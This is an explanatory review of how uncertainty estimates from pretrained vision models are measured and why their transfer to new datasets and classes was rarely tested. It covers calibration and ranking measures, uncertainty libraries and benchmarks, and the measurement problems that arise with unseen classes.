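# Why uncertainty estimates from pretrained vision models are rarely tested on new datasets

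## Uncertainty estimates, pretrained models and what transfer means

A pretrained vision model is a neural network that developers train on a large collection of images and other people reuse for their own tasks. Many of these models can attach an uncertainty estimate to each output, a number that should be higher when the model is more likely to be wrong about that image. Researchers usually check these estimates on images from the same source as the training images, but users mostly apply the models to their own photographs and categories. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) reported that the literature contained no test of whether the estimates carry over to new datasets, and built the *URL* benchmark to provide one.

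### The model and its two datasets

In a typical image classifier, an encoder turns an image x into a vector of numbers, the embedding e(x), and a much smaller classifier turns that vector into probabilities for a fixed list of classes. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the embedding has 2,048 entries. Training places the embeddings of images with similar content close together. Most computer-vision projects now start from an encoder that somebody else has trained, because the encoder often takes the most time and data to train (Kirchhof, 2024, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*).

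An ornithologist might want to identify 200 bird species in photographs using a model trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of 1.2 million photographs in a thousand everyday classes. Here ImageNet is the upstream dataset and the bird collection is the downstream dataset. The model's classifier is of little use because most of the 200 species have no class of their own in ImageNet, but its embedding is still useful. Two photographs of the same warbler species should have similar embeddings even though the training labels didn't include warblers, so the ornithologist can identify the bird in a new photograph by finding its nearest neighbour in a labelled reference collection.

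Zero-shot transfer means using the model this way without training it on any bird photographs from the new collection. Light fine-tuning means adapting it with a small labelled sample of those photographs. Both terms also apply to the uncertainty estimate. An estimate transfers zero-shot if it was trained only on ImageNet and still separates reliable from unreliable results on the bird photographs.

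### How a model produces an uncertainty estimate

The uncertainty estimate u(x) can be any real number, and there are several ways to get one.

- **Class probabilities.** If the classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.7, then u(x) = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A common alternative is the entropy of all the class probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share.
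- **Ensembles and dropout.** An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network by switching off random units and repeating the prediction. The averaged prediction, or the disagreement between the individual ones, gives u(x). The cost grows in proportion to the number of predictions.
- **Embeddings given as distributions.** The encoder outputs a centre and a spread in place of a single point. A blurred bird that could be any of five species should get a wide spread, and the spread serves as u(x).
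- **A separate head that predicts error.** A small extra network reads the embedding and learns to predict how large the model's loss will be on each image, a method known as loss prediction.

Some methods add an uncertainty estimate to a network that has already been trained. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) replace the network's activation functions with random functions whose average equals the original, so the network makes the same predictions but also gives their variance.

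Class probabilities are the usual baseline. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that correct predictions tend to have a higher top probability than wrong ones, so the top probability is useful for sorting predictions. The paper also showed that this probability can be misleading when read literally. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

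Transfer adds a further difficulty because an uncertainty estimate may be defined over the upstream classes rather than the new ones. When an ImageNet classifier is given an image of a warbler, it spreads its probability over ImageNet's thousand classes, so the entropy measures how hard it is to choose between classes such as "goldfinch" and "junco". This may be unrelated to how hard it is to tell this warbler from another. Spread in embedding space is computed without class names, as is the output of a loss-predicting head, although the head's training target may still be the loss on the upstream classes.

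### Calibration and ranking

There are two different things to want from an uncertainty estimate. One is calibration, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

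ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0 = 0.05.

Uncertainty estimates should also rank predictions well, with wrong predictions receiving higher uncertainty than right ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two errors have uncertainties 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct predictions have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The error has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Multiplying every uncertainty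 by ten would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

A model can score perfectly on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, describe two imaginary models that predict stock movements. Model A is right 95% of the time and attaches confidence 0.95 to every prediction, including its mistakes. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.4, a very poor score, but its AUROC is 1. An investor could avoid losses by acting only on B's predictions with confidence 0.6, since these are all correct.

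Fixing calibration therefore doesn't necessarily fix the ranking. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single constant before converting them to probabilities. Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC too. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) found that it improved calibration but not ranking. Part of the disagreement may come from how rescaling affects the order of the images. It cannot change the order when there are two classes, but it can when there are a thousand, because the top probability also depends on all the other scores. The new order isn't necessarily better.

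### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often divide uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image. A bird in thick fog, for example, may be impossible to identify however many birds the model has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with a sharp photograph of a species unlike anything in the training data. More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something additional can still reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A recording of the bird's song, for instance, might well identify the bird in the fog.

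A popular formula splits an ensemble's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual members' predictions, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which measures their disagreement. If two members each give "sparrow" and "finch" a probability of one half, the total is log 2, all of it aleatoric. If one member is instead certain of "sparrow" and the other is certain of "finch", the averaged prediction is still half and half, so the total is still log 2, but all of it is epistemic.

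Researchers already disagree about the second case. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that epistemic uncertainty in this case is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations still possible, since only two remain. They list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the disagreement part of the formula is not always the part that vanishes with more training data. The proof constructs a case where no amount of data from the setting in which the model operates removes the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained in another way does.

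Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci report an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates from a wide range of methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Estimates that agree so closely are very unlikely to measure separate causes of uncertainty. The terms are still useful for describing why a photograph is hard, but labeling a method's output "aleatoric" or "epistemic" is weak evidence of what it measures.

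### Four tests that are easy to confuse

Published evaluations of uncertainty estimates mostly use one of four tests. The tests share methods, measures and sometimes datasets, so readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

| Test | Images, for a model trained on ImageNet | What a good estimate does |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution calibration | Held-out ImageNet photographs | Agrees with how often the model is right |
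| Corrupted images of known classes | ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise or similar damage | Still agrees as accuracy falls |
| Out-of-distribution detection | A mixture of ImageNet photographs and bird photographs | Is higher for the birds than for the ImageNet photographs |
| Ranking within an unseen dataset | Bird photographs only | Is higher for the birds the model gets wrong than for those it gets right |

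In-distribution calibration has been studied the longest, and the results vary with the models tested. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly but had an expected calibration error of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.016.

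Readers cannot tell from a dataset's name which test a paper ran. Guo and colleagues also report calibration on bird species and car models, but they first trained their networks on those same collections, so the result is in-distribution. Much recent work on pretrained models also trains on the target dataset before testing. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) evaluates on flowers, pets and textures after fine-tuning on each, and *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) trains a new classification layer on the medical task before measuring uncertainty. Both papers measure how good the uncertainty estimates are once a user has labelled data and has trained on it, which is a reasonable thing to measure, but neither tests zero-shot transfer.

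Corrupting images moves them away from the training data without changing their classes. Hekler and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. As the corruption increased, the ECE rose for older networks but fell for newer ones, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the newer networks' underconfidence. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images removes that underconfidence, so it can make calibration worse on corrupted images even though the classes are the same. For EVA, one of the newer networks, it raised the ECE above the uncorrected value by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest strengths.

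Out-of-distribution detection means identifying images that come from a different source than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated this as a separate problem from detecting a classifier's errors, though later work often conflates the two. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that most papers on out-of-distribution detection state that their main purpose is to detect a classifier's wrong predictions, but then test only whether the method detects a shift in the data. They imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown an ape of a breed absent from its training data. If it answers "ape", the prediction is correct, yet a test that labels the new breed an outlier counts flagging the image as a success. The same test also counts it as a success when the method fails to flag a familiar-looking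 bear that the classifier mistakes for an ape.

The question here is how well uncertainty estimates rank images within an unseen dataset. Giving every unfamiliar image a high uncertainty does not help with this. If every ImageNet photograph gets an uncertainty of 0.1 and every bird photograph gets 0.9, out-of-distribution detection is perfect, but the AUROC among the birds is exactly 0.5. Kirchhof and colleagues found a milder version of this in real methods. They count an embedding as wrong when its nearest neighbour belongs to a different class, and call the resulting AUROC the R-AUROC. In their experiments, the methods that were good at spotting unfamiliar datasets were not necessarily good at ranking the images within them.

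### Deciding what to show an expert

Suppose the ornithologist has 10,000 photographs, the model misidentifies 2,000 of them, and a specialist has time to check 2,000. With a perfect ranking, the specialist sees all 2,000 errors, and the model is right on the rest. If the photographs are chosen at random, the specialist catches about 400 errors, and the other 1,600 remain among the 8,000 photographs left to the model. If the specialist has time for only 1,000, even a perfect ranking leaves 1,000 errors among 9,000 photographs, an accuracy of 89%. Rabanser and Papernot give the general limit. If the model is right on a fraction a of all images and keeps a fraction c of them, its accuracy on those it keeps is at most a/c or 1, whichever is smaller.

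An out-of-distribution detector doesn't help with this decision, because all 10,000 photographs come from outside ImageNet and an ideal detector would flag every one. A perfectly calibrated estimate doesn't help either if it gives every photograph the same confidence of 0.8.

On ImageNet, the quality of the ranking makes a large difference. Galil and colleagues found a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, that reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images with its highest confidence. Another network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach 95% on any share of the images, however small. Because these results are for the upstream dataset and its classes, they don't show which network would rank the ornithologist's photographs better.

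## What uncertainty libraries and benchmarks test

Free software libraries can add an uncertainty estimate to the ornithologist's existing network, and large benchmarks have already scored the estimates of hundreds of networks. Whether this work applies to birds depends on which data were used to train and test the estimates, and whether the classes differed between the two. Most of this work used the same classes for training and testing.

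### Fortuna

*Fortuna* (Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source library written mostly at Amazon. A user with uncertainty estimates from any model can use it for conformal prediction, which turns the estimates into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. A user with a trained network can pass in its raw outputs and use Fortuna to fit a temperature. A user willing to train from scratch can supply a network written in Flax, a neural-network library, and train it with Bayesian methods, which keep a distribution over possible weights instead of a single best setting.

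Each route needs labelled images from the user's own task. Conformal prediction needs a labelled validation set, temperature scaling needs a labelled calibration set, and Bayesian training also needs a full training set. Fortuna can therefore help an ornithologist only if they have labelled some bird images. The paper also warns that conformal sets can grow too large to be useful when they are built from inaccurate estimates. The user would want to know how accurate an estimate trained on ImageNet is on birds before relying on it, but Fortuna's own evaluation doesn't show this.

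The evaluation compares Fortuna's default settings, which combine SWAG and temperature scaling, with standard training. SWAG records a network's weights during training, fits a normal distribution to them, and averages the predictions of several networks drawn from that distribution. The table gives the ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Lower is better for both.

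| Dataset | ECE × 1,000, standard | ECE × 1,000, Fortuna | Brier, standard | Brier, Fortuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6.89 | 3.63 | 0.168 | 0.127 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.4 | 0.866 | 0.242 | 0.193 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.546 | 0.0635 | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| Corrupted MNIST | 0.172 | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 9.58 | 0.546 | 0.185 | 0.139 |

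The last row probably contains a copying error, because Fortuna's scores on Fashion MNIST are identical to the standard-training scores on MNIST, both on these two measures and on a third that the paper reports.

All five of the paper's tests, including corrupted MNIST, appear to be in-distribution, and so not to test what happens when the data change. The paper uses a convolutional network for the corrupted digits and a simpler network for the clean ones, and the corrupted digits get the better scores. That would be very odd if the convolutional network had seen only clean digits in training, so it was probably trained separately on the corrupted ones.

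### Libraries that start from a pretrained network

Lehmann, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Lightning UQ Box*, come closer to the way people use pretrained models. They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to estimate the wind speed of tropical cyclones from infrared satellite images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. To test whether higher uncertainty went with larger errors, they withheld predictions whose uncertainty passed a threshold and checked whether accuracy rose on the remaining images.

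The study first trained each uncertainty method on storm images, with 53,000 training images in one collection and 64,500 in the other. The encoder's starting weights came from an upstream dataset, but the uncertainty estimate was learned from the storm images. The study trained and tested on each collection separately. It did not train on one and test on the other, which would have been a natural test because the collections come from different satellites.

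*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) provides 26 measures and 27 ready-to-use datasets, a much wider choice than the other PyTorch libraries it surveys. In its main image benchmark, a vision transformer is pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned and tested on ImageNet-1k. With the error rate held at 5%, a single network could answer for 64.2% of the images and an ensemble of three for 67.6%. This result is useful evidence of how well the uncertainty estimates rank images, but only for the classes in the fine-tuning data.

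That benchmark uses new classes only as outliers to detect, and it labels all their images "unfamiliar". The ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.92 at telling ImageNet photographs from very different images and 0.79 at telling them from more similar ones. The library's outlier collections include iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and Places365 (scenes), all of which originally had class labels. A researcher could therefore use much the same images to check whether uncertainty is higher for wrong predictions within a new dataset.

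Uncertainty Baselines, a TensorFlow library from 2021, is harder to classify because it largely hosts other people's experiments. Kirchhof and colleagues cite it alongside Fortuna as an example of testing on the training dataset, but by then it also included the code for *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), whose experiments include new classes with only a few labelled images each.

### Benchmarks built on ImageNet's classes

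The largest benchmarks are large because they test existing networks. Galil and colleagues downloaded their 523 classifiers from two public repositories and scored them on ImageNet. They found that distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, improved both ranking and calibration more than adversarial training or pretraining on a larger dataset did. The effect of network size varied by family. Larger DLA networks ranked their errors better but were worse calibrated, while the reverse was true for XCiT. These results should help people choose an ImageNet classifier, but for classes outside ImageNet, Galil and colleagues refer to a companion paper on detecting them.

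Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, criticized earlier work for using small datasets with little or no difference between training and test classes. Their ImageNet-scale benchmark has four measures for classes inside the training set and three for classes outside it. A classifier cannot name a class it never learned, so on the outside classes the benchmark can test only out-of-distribution detection, not whether uncertainty estimates separate correct predictions from errors.

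Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 models on 79 datasets. All of the datasets use ImageNet's classes or a subset of them, so even when an image is hard to recognize, its correct label is one the classifier learned. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sculptures and other artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Most of the others are corrupted copies of the original photographs.

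Researchers disagree about how far good results carry over to new data, even when the classes stay the same. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared methods for improving calibration. According to Minderer and colleagues, the results showed that a method that helped on familiar images did not necessarily help on shifted ones. Minderer and colleagues compared network designs and found that the best-calibrated networks on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on its shifted versions. They concluded that designing for familiar data probably helps on unfamiliar data too. The two findings are compatible, because the choice of network and the choice of method could affect calibration differently. But Minderer and colleagues' conclusion is based entirely on datasets that keep ImageNet's classes, so it gives little reason to expect good estimates on a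 different set of classes, such as 200 species of birds.

Pretraining on a larger dataset didn't help calibration much either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the networks' expected calibration errors on ImageNet were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

Besides the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, Hekler and colleagues used ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. Between ordinary ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the ECE again moved in opposite directions, falling by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rising by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Hekler and colleagues also charted a selection of earlier calibration studies. Most used familiar data, some added artificial corruption, and only a few used naturally shifted photographs.

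They then moved four of their networks to four medical collections with new classes, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans, but they gave each network a new final layer and fully fine-tuned it on the medical images before the test. Even with plenty of labelled medical images to train on, choosing a network by its ImageNet calibration would have been a mistake. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with an ECE of 0.038 was much better calibrated than the convolutional ConvNeXt, but on all four medical collections the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers.

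Tran and colleagues objected in 2022 that much earlier work had concentrated on ImageNet and its corrupted versions. They assembled 40 datasets of images and text, covering ten types of task. For most of the image tasks, they still fine-tuned models on a dataset's training images and tested them on held-out or shifted images. Their seven shifted versions of ImageNet include video frames and ObjectNet, a collection of images of household objects. One of their medical tests comes closer to a change of class. The model is trained on retinal scans showing milder forms of diabetic eye disease and tested on more severe forms missing from the training data, although it has still learned from scans of the same kind.

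| Work | Data that trained the uncertainty estimate | Data that tested it | Are there new classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detommaso and colleagues | Each of five small datasets | The same dataset | No |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Storm or solar-power images | The same collection | No |
| Lafage and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet and outlier collections | Only as outliers |
| Galil and colleagues | ImageNet for nearly all models | ImageNet | No, apart from CLIP |
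| Minderer and colleagues | ImageNet for nearly all models | ImageNet and shifted versions | No, apart from CLIP |
| Hekler and colleagues | ImageNet, or a medical collection | The same dataset and shifted versions | Only after full fine-tuning |
| Tran and colleagues | Mostly the target dataset | The same dataset, shifted versions and outliers | Yes, in the few-label tests |

CLIP is the exception in two of the rows. It learned from images paired with text and classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

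### The claim that transfer was untested

In 2023, Kirchhof and colleagues claimed that nobody had tested transfer. That is true of Fortuna but too strong as a claim about all earlier work, partly because they were discussing transfer with a few labelled images as well as zero-shot transfer.

Tran and colleagues had studied the few-label case a year earlier. They gave pretrained networks 1, 5, 10 or 25 labelled images per class and examined calibration on nine datasets. One dataset covers 200 bird species, so the test suits an ornithologist who can label between 200 and 5,000 photographs. However, the new labels train a new classifier, whose class probabilities supply the uncertainty estimate. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a network can learn a new estimate and doesn't test whether an old one would still have worked.

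CLIP provides an even earlier test without any labelled images. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its level of accuracy, and Galil and colleagues counted it among the models that did well on all aspects of uncertainty estimation. Neither study presents this as a result about transfer, but it is, because ImageNet was a new dataset for CLIP. ImageNet is an easy case, though, because it mostly shows everyday things, which are common in the kind of images that CLIP learned from. The method also depends on having a name for each class, and an encoder that can only compare images can't use those names.

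Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledged four works that had applied models with uncertainty estimates to unseen datasets, but objected that their evaluations focused on the embeddings and left the uncertainty untested. This objection fits *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (Collier and colleagues, 2023) and *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (Cui and colleagues, 2023) better than it fits the other two.

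Ardeshir and Azizan (2022), in *Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning*, trained encoders on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, and tried to predict from an image's embedding whether a classifier would mislabel the image. One simple estimate computes embeddings for several altered versions of the image, such as cropped or recoloured ones, and adds up their variance. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, this estimate detected errors on CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 0.65.

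Ardeshir and Azizan also tested their encoders on images of birds and house numbers, but only to see whether the uncertainty estimates could distinguish these from CIFAR photographs. On house numbers, the same estimate had an AUROC of 0.39, worse than chance, meaning that the unfamiliar digits tended to get lower uncertainty than the familiar photographs. The study did not test how well the estimates ranked errors within a new dataset.

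In *Probabilistic Embeddings Revisited*, Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2022) tested uncertainty estimates on classes absent from training. They trained seven existing methods that represent an image as a distribution, plus a variant of their own, on collections of birds, cars, clothes and online products. They then checked whether a method's confidence could identify images whose nearest neighbour belonged to a different class, which are the errors that the R-AUROC counts. But the training and test images came from the same collection, so a model tested on unseen birds had already learned from other birds. Kirchhof describes this standard practice as a small domain shift.

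The results were poor. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how often the best confidence threshold correctly sorted matches into right and wrong. Calling every match right gives a score equal to Recall@1, the share of images whose nearest neighbour has the same class. On birds, the largest gain over that baseline among methods with a Recall@1 above 50% was from 60.8% to 63.6%. On cars, one method scored 60.2%, slightly below the 60.4% it would have scored by calling every match wrong, though well above its Recall@1 of 39.6%.

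Karpukhin and colleagues concluded that these methods cannot predict errors accurately, but their measure cannot support such a strong conclusion. Suppose that 10 of 100 matches are wrong, and that an estimate assigns the same high uncertainty to 30 images, including all 10 errors, and the same low uncertainty to the rest. Flagging the 30 images as errors classifies 80 matches correctly, while flagging nothing classifies 90 correctly, so the estimate appears worthless by this measure. Yet its AUROC is 0.89, and a specialist who checked the 30 images would find every error. Karpukhin and colleagues also said that they could not judge how well confidence generalizes, because the gains were small even on the classes used for training.

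Face recognition is probably the oldest exception. These systems usually compare people who were not in the training data, so unseen classes are normal. Yichun Shi and Anil Jain's *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) represents each face as a distribution in embedding space. An existing network supplies the centre, and a small added module learns the spread. Shi and Jain used the spread to filter out low-quality images and make recognition more robust.

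Researchers can test such a filter by discarding the images with the lowest confidence, measuring performance on the rest, and repeating this with larger shares discarded. Karpukhin and colleagues ran this test on their unseen classes and credited a 2021 face-recognition paper by Li and colleagues as one source of the procedure. If performance improves as more images are discarded, the uncertainty estimate works on classes it was not trained on.

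This counts against the claim that nobody had tested transfer, but perhaps only slightly. The training and test images are all faces, and much of what makes a face image hard, such as blur or low resolution, has little to do with who the person is. Two similar warblers, by contrast, can be hard to tell apart even in sharp photographs. Karpukhin and colleagues also reported in 2022 that earlier work on probabilistic embeddings, most of it about faces, had not studied whether confidence predicts verification and retrieval errors.

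The benchmark by Kirchhof and colleagues still seems to have been the first to measure how well uncertainty estimates trained on general photographs ranked errors in a different dataset, without training on that dataset or using its class names. None of the earlier works described here did this.

### Practical reasons for the gap

Uncertainty estimates from pretrained vision models are rarely tested on new datasets partly because the usual measures need predictions over a known list of classes. There are also practical reasons, but the sources document only some of them.

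Detommaso and colleagues built their library to make advanced uncertainty methods simpler for practitioners to use, and Lehmann and colleagues designed their toolbox so that users need to supply only a dataset and a configuration file for large experiments. Someone who brings a labelled dataset to a library wants to know how a method performs on that dataset. This is probably why the developers tested their libraries in the same way, although neither paper says so.

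The supply of prepared datasets probably also matters, since researchers presumably run the tests that are ready to use. Lafage and colleagues provide automatic downloads and fixed splits, and for outlier detection they use the splits of an existing benchmark, OpenOOD. For birds and cars, however, Karpukhin and colleagues had to divide the classes into development and test halves themselves.

Such splits were easy to find, however. Researchers in metric learning, which trains encoders to place similar images close together, had used them for years, and Kirchhof and colleagues took theirs from a 2020 benchmark in that field. But according to Karpukhin and colleagues, recent metric-learning benchmarks had left out the methods that estimate uncertainty. The papers proposing those methods rarely compared them with each other either, and Karpukhin and colleagues found only two of the 15 comparisons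 they looked for. Metric learning had the unseen classes while another field had most of the uncertainty methods, which may explain much of the gap.

Uncertainty estimates may rarely be tested on new datasets because of the work and computing time involved, which are partly documented. Lafage and colleagues say that making many methods work together adds development and maintenance work, which limits what their library covers. Training also takes a lot of computing time. The experiments of Kirchhof and colleagues took 3.2 GPU-years, or about 28,000 hours on a single graphics processor, while those of Lehmann and colleagues took six hours each on average.

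The computation required explains only part of why transfer is rarely tested, and no source reports that anyone avoided testing it for that reason. A controlled comparison takes a lot of computation because every method has to train on the same upstream data, but a rougher test takes little work. Galil and colleagues scored 523 networks that other people had trained, and Kirchhof and colleagues needed only four extra lines of code to add their measure to an existing embedding benchmark. Anyone could have easily run a few dozen downloaded classifiers on a bird dataset, so habit and the choice of prepared datasets look like better explanations for why this didn't happen sooner.

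## Why the usual measures fail on new classes, and what can replace them

Running a downloaded ImageNet classifier on bird photographs is easy, but scoring its uncertainty estimates is harder. The usual measures compare each estimate with whether the model named the right class, but an ImageNet classifier has no output for most of the 200 species in the photographs.

### Scores that need a class decision

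Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a Canada warbler a probability of 0.6 for "goldfinch" and 0.2 for "junco", and spreads the rest over ImageNet's other 998 classes. The likelihood score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, but ImageNet has no class for Canada warblers, so the score can't be computed. The ordinary AUROC compares wrong predictions with correct ones, but every prediction for a species outside ImageNet is wrong, so there are no pairs to compare. One could still compute an ECE with an accuracy of zero in every bin, but it would equal the model's average confidence, so the model with the lowest average confidence would score best.

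Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that these measures work only for classes the model already knows. To get class predictions for new classes, earlier researchers in zero-shot learning built a classifier from either descriptions of the classes' attributes or a typical embedding for each class. This requires the user to have information about the classes in advance, and a wrong answer may come from the added classifier rather than from the embedding.

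### A probability of error depends on the task

An encoder could instead output the probability that its embedding will lead to a mistake, without reference to any classes. But this probability depends on what the user does with the embedding. Suppose the ornithologist sorts photographs into 200 species, while a park warden sorts the same photographs into songbirds, waterbirds and birds of prey. A grainy photograph of a distant warbler might have a 60% chance of being assigned to the wrong species and a 2% chance of being assigned to the wrong group. The encoder receives the same image in both cases, so it outputs the same number, which cannot be right for both users.

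Kirchhof and colleagues argue that nobody can calibrate an uncertainty estimate before the downstream task is known. Until then, the developer doesn't know how many classes a classification task will have, or what loss another kind of task will use, or even the range of that loss. If somebody uses the embedding to estimate a bird's wingspan, the error is a length, so a probability of being wrong has no clear meaning.

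A user with labelled photographs can turn a good uncertainty ranking into probabilities later. With 500 photographs, for example, they could sort them by uncertainty, divide them into five groups of 100, and use each group's error rate as the probability of error for new photographs that fall into it. Many users don't need probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues point out that one can choose a cut-off directly on labelled validation images, for instance to reject only 20% of cases or to keep the error rate below 5%. In their tests on CIFAR-100, the cut-offs held on ordinary test images but began to fail on corrupted ones, so the validation images need to resemble the images the user will meet.

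Unlabelled photographs are not generally enough to calibrate an uncertainty estimate. The average of calibrated error probabilities equals the error rate, so anyone who could calibrate an estimate without labels could also work out a model's accuracy without them. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that working out accuracy without labels is generally as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data. Any method that appears to do so relies on assumptions about how the data have changed.

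Their own method learns a confidence threshold from labelled upstream images, then predicts that accuracy on new images will equal the share whose confidence is above it. Its predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on changes such as image corruption, newly collected test sets and unfamiliar subgroups. In those tests the images still belonged to the classifier's original classes, so the results don't show that the method would work on the ornithologist's birds.

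### A constant guess can look perfect

Even when the task is known, a model can have zero calibration error while its uncertainty estimates fail to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. The imaginary stock-market model that was always 95% confident had an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Any developer can get the same result by using a model's overall error rate as the uncertainty estimate for every photograph.

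In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured the accuracy of a widely downloaded vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images. They then used that one number as the model's confidence for each of 40,000 other images.

| Confidence used | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 85.14% | 0.0942 | 0.65 |
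| After temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.0259 | 0.57 |
| The same for every image | 85.14% | 0.0018 | 1.45 |

The constant scored about 14 times better than temperature scaling on ECE, and accuracy did not reveal the problem. The log-likelihood did, so Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting it or the Brier score alongside the ECE. This is sensible for ImageNet, but both scores require a probability for the correct class, which is missing for new classes. The AUROC also reveals the problem, and it only requires ranking predictions by uncertainty.

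Other calibration measures have a similar weakness. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) compares two forecasters of yes-or-no events, one that always answers 0.5 and one that gives each event's true probability. The first forecaster's calibration error shrinks towards zero as the events accumulate, while the second's is at least one third. This can happen when every true probability is different, because a correct forecast of 0.6 is then compared with a single outcome, either 0 or 1. According to the paper, always forecasting the overall average did at least as well as forecasting the true probabilities on every previously known calibration measure.

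Grouping forecasts into bins reduces this effect, but the result depends on the bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that the ECE can't be estimated with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions. They propose sorting predictions by stated probability and comparing neighbors, and find that this tracks the ECE better than binning does. Their measure still needs a stated probability and a known outcome, so it is no easier to use on new classes.

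### Uncertainty as predicted loss

To replace these measures, Kirchhof and colleagues start from a general definition that they credit to Lahlou and colleagues. A model makes some decision about an image, a loss says how bad the decision was, and the uncertainty estimate should predict that loss:

u(x) should increase with E[loss of the decision about x]

This covers the familiar cases. If the model predicts a number and the loss is squared error, the expected loss of the best prediction is the variance of the quantity being predicted. If the model predicts a class and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the probability of being wrong.

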